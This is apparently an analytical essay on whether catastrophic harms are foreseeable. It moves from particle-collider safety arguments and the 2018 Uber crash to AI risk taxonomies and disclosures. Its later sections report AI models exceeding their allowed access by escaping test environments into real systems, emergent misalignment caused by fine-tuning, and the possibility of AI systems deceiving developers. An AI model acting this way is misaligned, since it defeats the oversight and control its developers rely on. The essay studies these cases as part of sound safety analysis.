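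The fear at the LHC was mostly about microscopic black holes, and physicists had three arguments against it. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably stay electrically charged, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped and collected any that cosmic rays had made. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones. The second argument gets stronger if the first fails, because neutralizing a black hole depends on much the same physics as its evaporation.

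### Why our own survival is weak evidence

The Moon's survival is better evidence about a hazard than the Earth's, because observers can only look back from a planet that has survived. Suppose that some natural process destroyed half of all inhabited planets every 100 million years. After 4 billion years only about one in a trillion would be left, but anyone living on it would look back on 4 billion years without a disaster, just as people on a perfectly safe planet would. As *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) puts it, we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow, but we can't expect to find traces of one yesterday that would have prevented our existence today.

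Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, address this problem in two ways. First, they consider objects whose destruction we would probably have survived to notice, such as the other planets and very old stars. Their survival is good evidence against natural strangelets and black holes, unless destroying one body would release particles that then destroyed the Earth.

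This doesn't work for vacuum decay, another disaster that people feared from colliders. Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough event might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody could see it happen elsewhere and live, because the destruction would arrive at the same time as the light from the event.

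Tegmark and Bostrom estimate such a hazard from the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets so late, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Using an estimate of when habitable planets formed, they calculate how unlikely the Earth's late date would be at different rates of destruction. If destruction came more often than about once in 1.1 billion years, the chance of a date this late would be less than 1 in 1,000. They combine this limit with the Brookhaven review's suggestion that such disasters would occur naturally at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would cause them, which gives an annual accelerator risk below 10⁻¹².

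Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that the argument from the Earth's date contains a fundamental error. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. If planets face a constant danger after they form, early and late ones are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, so the date of formation is not evidence about the size of the danger. The objection seems right for asteroids and strangelets. It is weaker for vacuum decay, which could ruin a region of space before any planet formed there, and Tegmark and Bostrom needed the date most for vacuum decay. Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000, because the ratio might be only 10 under the Brookhaven review's more cautious assumptions.

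Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not generally cover disasters that become possible only through new technology. The bound applies to particle accelerators because cosmic rays cause similar collisions. If a Type-0 technology creates conditions that have never occurred in nature, the Moon and the age of the Earth provide no evidence about its risk.

### When the safety argument itself is wrong

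The other approach is to include the reviewers' own fallibility in the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the total chance of X is the chance that X happens and A is true, plus the chance that X happens and A is false. By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes:

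P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The term P(X|A) means the probability of X given A, and it is the only part that a safety report normally calculates. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. The report looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. We also think that, even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

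The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the stated risk would barely reduce it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of black-hole probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If we use that figure and keep the other two guesses, the total is still about one in a million. But if the stated risk is 10 per cent, the possibility of a flaw hardly changes the result.

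To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues begin with retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. In hospitals, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involved a dosing error. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

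These figures make it hard to claim that the chance of a flaw in a careful physics review is anywhere near one in a billion. They don't directly measure how often such a review reaches the wrong conclusion. Physics may be less prone to error than medicine, and a rounding mistake rarely turns a safe experiment into a dangerous one.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds.

- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
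- **Model:** the designers of Castle Bravo understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction.
- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactivity was heating it.

Errors of theory are closest to a Type-0 hazard, because checking the arithmetic will not reveal them.

In the collider reviews, the argument from exploding stars had around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, roughly 150,000 times the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ that the argument was meant to establish. RHIC had also been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the survivorship problem, and if Kent is right, their correction contained another mistake.

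The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. To show how much it matters, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without further argument, and that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word.

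Jaffe and colleagues remark that a loophole in the cosmic-ray argument from the Moon removes one reason for dismissing strangelets but does not make them any more likely. The theoretical reasons for dismissing them remain. This is a good reason to choose a low value for P(X|not A) when the flaw is in the cosmic-ray argument. It helps much less if the theory is wrong, since the theory is why strangelets looked so unlikely.

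Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't rule out every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also allow for their own method being wrong. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and the report's 10⁻⁹ is right, the combined estimate is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

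Ord and colleagues propose seeking independent arguments, as the physicists did with black holes. Two arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of both failing, if their failures are independent. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. Kent wrote the 2000 paper as a devil's advocate for the same reason.

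### What carries over to AI

The formula also applies to AI, since a developer's argument that a system is safe could be flawed like any other. The collider arguments were strong because physicists had a well-tested theory of what happens when nuclei collide, and because similar collisions had occurred in nature for billions of years. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system more capable than any before it will behave, and no natural experiments with such systems.

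AI developers can test weaker systems first, much as physicists learned from RHIC before starting the LHC. But physicists had reason to think that strangelets became less likely at higher energies, so results from RHIC made the LHC look safer. AI developers have no such reason to expect the danger to shrink as capabilities grow.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews studies of AI properties that could lead to a loss of control and finds only weak support for such scenarios. The paper attributes this to immature evaluation science and says the finding does not mean that the risk is low. In Kent's terms, the studies do not yet provide a useful bound. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless treats loss of control as a risk that companies must assess and mitigate, as *The Loss of Control Playbook*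 (2025) explains.

For now the estimates are mostly personal judgments, and some are very high. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety partly because he did not know how worried to be.

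*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends such judgments. Engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and people who must decide have to use the rough probabilities they have. That is reasonable, although the shuttle had flown before. At a risk of 10 per cent, the formula's correction for flawed arguments makes little difference. It would matter much more if a developer claimed that the risk was one in a million.

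In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT define a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. Tegmark has called on the companies building such systems to calculate it.

The Compton constant is named for Arthur Compton, who reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced this figure. Hans Bethe, whom Kent consulted through an intermediary, thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high. The number has changed in retelling. Tegmark's group gives it as three in 100,000, while News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*,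 an archived news report, has one in three million. A Compton constant for AI would need a better basis than the original, and developers do not yet have a tested theory that could provide it.

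## Is an unintended harm also an unforeseen one?

In the 1940s, physicists foresaw that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and checked whether it could. If they had wrongly ruled this out, the disaster would have been unintended but foreseen, whereas Castle Bravo's extra yield was neither intended nor foreseen. An AI accident only has to be unintended, but a Type-0 hazard also has to be hidden. Many writers treat "unintended" and "unforeseen" as synonyms, which makes the two categories look more alike than they are.

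### How "unintended" replaced "unanticipated"

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published an article on the "unanticipated consequences" of purposive social action. Merton focused mainly on organizations, which usually state their aims and procedures but still get results they did not foresee. His explanations included ignorance, error and ideological blindness.

In a later book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton used "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably. By then he was studying customs that have effects their participants don't intend. His best-known example is the Hopi rain dance, which may hold the group together even though it doesn't bring rain. The dancers' intentions mattered more to his argument than their expectations, so "unintended" was the natural word. The book became one of the most cited in social science, and "unintended consequences" overtook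 "unanticipated consequences" in print in the early 1960s. About fifty years later, Google Scholar returned some 110,000 results for the first phrase and 15,100 for the second.

The newer phrase is imprecise because it covers both harm that people don't foresee and harm that they foresee but would rather avoid. The second kind is common. Doctors who prescribe a drug, for example, know that it may cause nausea, but they accept that risk because they expect the drug to do more good than harm.

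| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | A drug relieves the patient's pain | (empty) |
| **Unintended** | The drug causes a known side effect | The drug causes a side effect nobody knew about |

The cell for intended but unanticipated results is empty because people can't aim at a result without having it in mind. This is true only if "anticipated" means "seen as a possibility". Someone who buys a lottery ticket is trying to win but doesn't expect to, so if "anticipated" meant "expected", a lottery win would belong in that cell.

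Foreseen but unwanted harms are common in politics. In 2010 China recorded 118 boys born for every 100 girls, largely because families limited to one child often wanted a son. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, officials foresaw this imbalance and stopped scholars from discussing it, though writers on the one-child policy often call it an unintended consequence, which suggests that officials didn't foresee it. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, found that advisers had told presidents in detail where their steps into the Vietnam War would lead, though many Americans believed that the presidents had stumbled into it one small step at a time.

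Saying that nobody intended these results is true, but it is also convenient for the people responsible, because most listeners will assume they didn't know. An investigator needs to find out why nobody saw the harm coming or, if people did foresee it, why they went ahead. They may have thought the alternatives were worse, been gambling, or not much cared.

### Where Type-0 and accidents belong

Type-0 catastrophes belong in the unintended and unanticipated cell, but they take up only a small part of it. The cell also includes events that did not devastate civilization, such as Castle Bravo's unexpected yield. A wartime race in which both sides know of a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere belongs in the cell for unintended but anticipated harm, as does a known risk that a united humanity agrees to take.

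AI accidents are unintended harms, whether or not anyone foresaw them, while the harms of malicious misuse are intended. A car has an accident whether it fails in a way nobody had imagined or in exactly the way its engineers had warned about.

The strangelet example shows that we need a threshold for how seriously people must take a possible harm before it counts as foreseen. If RHIC had destroyed the Earth after its safety review, somebody would have anticipated the disaster, but only in the weakest sense. Bostrom still uses strangelets to illustrate Type-0, so a "hidden" risk is best understood as one that nobody saw as a serious possibility.

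But this threshold would let people make a hazard "hidden" simply by refusing to take it seriously. The Brookhaven committee investigated strangelets before dismissing them. A developer who dismisses a warning without investigating it is in a worse position, even if both sincerely believe that the risk is negligible. The table records only what people knew, so telling the two cases apart also requires asking what they should have known.

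### What the Uber car detected

The fatal Uber crash of 2018 is a good test of these distinctions because it looks like a surprise at first, but less so once the details are known. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in February 2019 that the engineers who turned off the car's emergency braking feared oversensitive brakes would make it look bad next to its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

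The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), appeared nine months later and complicates the story. The victim, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, was traveling at about 44 mph when it detected her.

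| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in its path, recognized an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
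| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

The car hit a pedestrian at 39 mph. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. The software also couldn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car had detected something with plenty of time to brake, but it did not recognize the danger until 1.2 seconds before the crash.

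The car lacked two kinds of emergency braking. Uber had designed its system to wait one second in an emergency, in case the alarm was false or the human operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, as it always was when Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

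Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, which allowed both systems to run together.

These technical explanations don't rule out the pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is both faulty and embarrassing to show to a new boss. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. But the board also blamed weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, which it traced to Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

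Nobody at Uber wanted a test car to kill a pedestrian, but the company had anticipated some of the risk. Its cars had driven the route where the crash happened about 50,000 times. Operators had occasionally encountered people crossing in the middle of the block, and their training covered this. Uber also expected a system still in development to make mistakes, and relied on the operator to catch them. The NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations.

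It is less clear that Uber foresaw other parts of the crash. People who watch a machine drive well for hours tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognized this risk. It is also unclear whether anyone had predicted the particular sequence of classifications, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle. The more precisely we describe a harm, the less likely it is that anyone foresaw it, so a company can nearly always say that it didn't foresee *this* accident. A fairer test is whether it foresaw the harm in enough detail to do something about it. By that test, Uber anticipated the crash, though it didn't intend it. It knew that people jaywalked and that its software made mistakes, and it could have kept a second braking system running.

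The crash also only partly fits the usual definition of an AI accident. Nobody intended the harm or the misreading of the pedestrian that helped cause it, but the engineers had specified the one-second delay, which also contributed.

### Does the word "accident" excuse anyone?

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone says the Uber crash had structural causes but was also an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence. A commenter objected that the engineers must have realized that turning off a brake would probably make the car less safe, and had chosen looking good over safety. A co-author replied that "can partly be described as an accident" might have been better wording.

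The machine-learning researcher David Krueger objects to the word "accident" more generally. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulators stop them, as they would any technology whose harms fall largely on other people. If that ends in disaster, Krueger thinks calling it an accident would absolve the people who built the technology, some of whom "almost certainly" knew better. Krueger thinks "misuse" would also be wrong, because it suggests that someone intended the disaster, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

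Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that when a company releases a product, "accident" can suggest that the company is to blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that the fault lay in the situation and not with any person or company. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would make people think developers only need to be more careful, when competition and other incentives push them to be less careful.

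Several others in the discussion took Shah's side on the meaning of "accident". John Wentworth associates industrial accidents with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated". Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu countered that people who work in road safety are dropping the word because it suggests that nobody was at fault. The NTSB offers some support to both sides. It does not assign legal fault, but its "accident report" on the Uber crash listed Uber's failures at length.

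Shah's example shows that an accident can be somebody's fault, but it doesn't address Krueger's other complaint, that people who say "accident" often go on to reason as if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Blame and foresight don't always go together. A doctor who warns a patient about a side effect has foreseen it and may have done nothing wrong, while a builder who never checks the ground may be to blame for a collapse they didn't expect at all. The law handles such cases with grades between deliberate harm and blameless accident, such as recklessness and negligence.

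Krueger also wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident". This would reserve the word for unanticipated harm and bring it closer to Type-0, but it wouldn't suit Byrnes's purpose. Byrnes wants a simple way to tell newcomers that an AI system might kill everyone even though the people who switched it on didn't want that, because many newcomers assume the danger must come from terrorists or dictators. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether anyone foresaw the disaster. Krueger later clarified that the main objection was to dividing all risks into accidents and misuse, and Byrnes agreed that this was a bad division. If two countries' AI systems fought a war and killed everyone in the crossfire, Byrnes would call that neither an accident nor misuse.

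The word seems harmless if it only means that nobody wanted the result. It becomes misleading when it is the only thing people record about an event, because it leaves out whether anyone had been warned.

### Taxonomies that ask about foresight

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, ask about foresight and intent separately. Their taxonomy covers harm from AI on the scale of a whole society, and it sorts cases by a series of questions:

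1. Is one group, such as a company, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the case is one of "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to do harm? If not, the case is one of "willful indifference". If so, it is weaponization, by criminals or by a state.

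Invented stories illustrate the categories. In the "bigger than expected" story, a company tests a chatbot that gives advice about stress, and nearly all the testers are happy with it. After its release, more than half of people in their twenties come to use it. The bot often tells users to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, and whole groups of friends given the same advice leave their jobs or colleges together. Testing did not reveal this problem because it did not include groups of friends.

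The "worse than expected" story is about a tool that writes emails for more than a billion users and learns from which suggestions they accept. People accept more suggestions when the tool makes them nervous about offending someone, so its users gradually learn to keep secrets and distrust each other. The company had hoped for a large effect on society, but it did not intend to spread secrecy and distrust.

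Both stories belong in the unintended and unanticipated cell, as would a Type-0 catastrophe. The questions were written for AI, but they also distinguish Bostrom's two examples from physics. The makers of the atomic bomb expected it to change the world, so if it had ignited the air, the result would have been worse than expected. Particle physicists expect to learn something about matter, so a strangelet disaster would be bigger than expected.

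"Willful indifference" covers cases where the creators expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm. The label implies that they didn't care about the harm, which the definition doesn't require. A government that released a risky technology after long public debate, because it expected the technology to save more lives than it took, would get the same label as a company that ignored the danger for profit. The government isn't indifferent, even if it turns out to be wrong.

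It can also be hard to say what "the creators" expected. In Critch and Russell's story of willful indifference, a company's automated testing system learns to attract users by making them cause problems for each other that only the company's products can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds nothing wrong because nobody can interpret the system. Some people in the company suspect the harm, while others can say they have seen no proof of it.

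The answer can also change over time. Once the makers of the email tool notice that it is harming people, they can no longer call the harm unexpected. If they leave the tool running unchanged, its category changes from "worse than expected" to "willful indifference."

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the most comprehensive catalog of AI risks, handles foresight less well. It collects the risks described in other people's classifications, and the March 2026 version contains 1,725 of them from 74 documents. The team coded 1,480 by cause, including whether each was intentional. They classed 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, and the intent was unclear for the other 30 per cent or so.

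The definitions behind these figures don't support reading them as equal shares of misuse and accidents. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. The project's website, MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, uses the same wording. Taken literally, this means that a doctor who prescribes a drug expecting it to cause nausea causes the nausea intentionally. The definitions therefore have no separate category for harm that people foresee but don't want, and count it as intentional.

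The definition also applies to the goals of AI systems. If an AI system deceives its developers because doing so helps it reach its goal, the risk could count as intentional, even though the developers did not want this and most writers would call the result an accident. A separate code records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, so a careful user could identify some of these cases.

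In practice the coders may not have applied the definition so literally. They tried to record each risk as its original authors had presented it, without guessing at intent. So if an author wrote "unintended" and meant "unforeseen", the ambiguity remained in the data. One person coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. The percentages count descriptions of risks in published documents and don't measure how often the harms occur or how severe they are.

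The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of real events, offers the same taxonomy. Someone using it to classify the Uber crash would probably choose "unintentional", since nobody expected a death on that drive. The label would not show that Uber had trained its operators to watch for people crossing the road.

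## Were the hazards behind AI accidents known in advance?

Before the 2018 crash, Uber knew that people crossed roads in the middle of the block and that its software made mistakes, but probably nobody there had predicted that the software would take a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Whether the company knew about the hazard depends on how much knowledge we ask for. People can know about a failure at three depths:

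- **Kind:** they know that such a failure can happen. Chatbots, for example, sometimes invent legal cases.
- **Mechanism:** they know how it happens. A chatbot learns to produce text that resembles its training data, and an invented case can look very much like a real one.
- **Instance:** they know that this system will fail in this way. This chatbot will invent a precedent if a lawyer asks for one on this point.

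It is easy to name a kind of hazard, such as AI systems making mistakes. Knowing the mechanism is more useful because it shows people what to calculate or test. The Manhattan Project's physicists knew how a bomb might ignite the air, so they could calculate whether it would. Castle Bravo's designers gave a range for the yield, so they knew their prediction might be off, but they didn't know that lithium-7 would add so much to the explosion.

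People don't always reach these depths in order. AI developers often discover a failure long before anyone can explain it, because they can ask a model thousands of questions and count the bad answers without understanding what caused them.

### What companies had told their investors

The largest body of evidence about foresight comes from company filings. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and may face legal liability if they mislead. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and looked up the filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. For 1,901 incidents, they found filings from both before and after the event.

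They sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the 24 risk types of the AI Risk Repository, then checked whether a company had disclosed each incident's type by the time the incident began. Language models did most of the sorting. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's.

| Incidents | Share whose risk type the company had already disclosed |
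|---|---|
| All 1,901 | 44.8% |
| System failures | 62% |
| Social system harms | 1% |
| Tesla's incidents | 93% |
| Alphabet's incidents | 44% |
| Meta's incidents | 41% |
| Incidents at 137 companies with few disclosures | 17% |

"System failures" are cases where a system breaks down, makes errors or has a security weakness. They are the closest match to accidents, though they include some deliberate attacks. "Social system harms" are damage to things like democratic processes or the supply of reliable news.

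Disclosure of system failures has improved a great deal. In 2016–19, 61 per cent of system failures were of a type that the company mentioned neither before the incident nor in its next filing. By 2024–26 that share had fallen to 19 per cent. All 36 system failures of a disclosed type in the earlier period were Tesla's, so much of the change comes from other companies starting to disclose these types of failure too. Tesla had warned investors about accidents involving its driver-assistance features before most of those accidents happened.

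Nearly two-thirds of the companies' system failures match a passage in an earlier filing, but such a passage usually shows at most that the company knew about that kind of failure, and it is often weak evidence even of that. When two people checked 94 of the matches, they agreed that the earlier passage described the harm in 89, but almost half of those 89 depended on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Some passages are more specific. In January 2026, Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", which partly identifies a mechanism, since prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an AI system will read.

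Companies also have reasons to disclose risks they haven't looked into. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies disclosed cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. AI disclosures rose across many risk types at once after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This looks more like a response to a shared event than dozens of companies each discovering hazards in their own products.

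Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, which removed any link between a particular incident and a particular warning. After the shuffling, 54 per cent of system failures still matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 62 per cent in the real data. This test probably makes the warnings look less informative than they were, because shuffling changes very little at a company whose incidents are nearly all of one type. Even so, a good part of the 62 per cent reflects which companies had the failures and how many risks those companies listed.

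A company's failure to disclose a risk is equally poor evidence that it didn't know about it. In 1,049 cases the company had not disclosed the risk type beforehand, and in 950 of those its next filing still didn't mention it, although the harm had happened and had usually been in the news. Most of these companies can hardly have been unaware of the risk by then. More likely, they didn't consider it material. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type in only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple in 12 of 72, perhaps because a single AI failure is too small to matter to investors in a company of that size. The 1 per cent figure for social system harms has a similar explanation, since a harm spread over the whole public rarely gives anyone a claim against the company.

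The sample also leaves out companies that didn't file with the SEC. One of them, OpenAI, is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

### A discovery nobody was looking for

Some failures do take specialists by surprise. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several finished language models, training them a little further on a narrow set of code examples with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. It did not appear when the training code was secure or when the examples presented insecure code as educational.

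Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered it by accident, and that later papers often described it as unexpected. The accident is good evidence that Betley's team hadn't predicted the result, though someone else might have.

How surprising the result was also depends on how broadly we describe it. Earlier research had exposed limits in the methods developers use to make models safe, so people knew in broad terms that training can make a model behave in ways its developers don't want. A model that gives hostile answers about unrelated subjects after training on flawed code is a much more specific failure, and a developer checking training data for hateful text would have had no obvious reason to remove a badly written program.

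The effect was common. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports results for three models, fine-tuned one each on medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its training subject, eight times per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent.

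Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training data is harmless. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on unusual but innocent preferences. Of their coherent answers, 5.9 per cent were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological ones. The rate was 4.0 per cent in an earlier experiment with deliberately bad code. Small differences between these rates mean little, because each rate depends on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. But the result is a problem for any precaution that relies on screening out malicious examples.

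Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect to a pattern of activity inside the model. Strengthening this pattern in the original model pushed it further toward misalignment than strengthening any other pattern the researchers ranked. The training documents that activated the pattern most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters, so the paper calls it a "toxic persona". On this account, the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning led it to act like one of them.

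Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. Before any fine-tuning, they fed the training examples and 822 test questions to the original models and measured the distance between the two in the models' internal activity. They then fine-tuned the models and had another AI system score the answers for "evilness". Questions closer to the training data got more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the ranking by distance exactly reversed the ranking by evilness, and 0 would mean no relationship.) The original models showed almost no pattern, at −0.07. Distance also made no difference when a prompt told a model to be evil, which suggests that fine-tuning does something other than activate an evil persona.

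They also showed that changing the form of the training data but not its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, weakened the effect by 52.5 per cent on average. Earlier work had suggested that all these models shift in roughly the same internal direction. In one model, Li and colleagues found that the shifts after medical and financial training were very similar (0.77, where 1 would mean the same direction), but the shifts after medical and insecure-code training were not (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical version of that model made its answers worse.

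Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is predictable, and they show that distances measured before training predict which questions will get misaligned answers. But the correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at whichever layer of the model gave the best result, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. They also already knew about the effect when they set out to predict it, whereas nobody had told Betley's team to measure the distance between insecure code and questions about everyday life.

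A harder test is predicting what new training data will do to a particular model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports that leading language models are not naturally good at this. A purpose-built forecaster did significantly better than chance, and it picked out troublesome examples that OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data missed. Models trained on real data edited with the forecaster often did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment, but it was unclear whether they behaved any better.

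These failures are hard to predict partly because models differ so much. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and 13 datasets and finds large differences in susceptibility, with no clear relationship to model size. Two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can go wrong in quite different ways, and a low rate can hide a large change in a single behavior. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the variation may be chance. Developers have known about this kind of failure since 2025, but the mechanism is in dispute and forecasts of particular instances are only somewhat better than guessing.

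### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that AI models had gone beyond their test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents in which it describes a new model and its test results.

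Anthropic didn't know that the tests had a connection to the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had put them online. So the company knew about this kind of failure and something about its mechanism, but it did not foresee this instance. A cautious developer might still have planned for a network misconfiguration, which is a familiar problem in computing.

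Anthropic was also slow to learn about one incident. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Staff discovered a fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when they were gathering material for outside reviewers and found transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

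### Warnings of catastrophe

There are no past AI catastrophes to compare with earlier documents, so the evidence of foresight is what people have said. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement did not describe how extinction might happen or give a probability, so it showed only that the signatories took this kind of disaster seriously.

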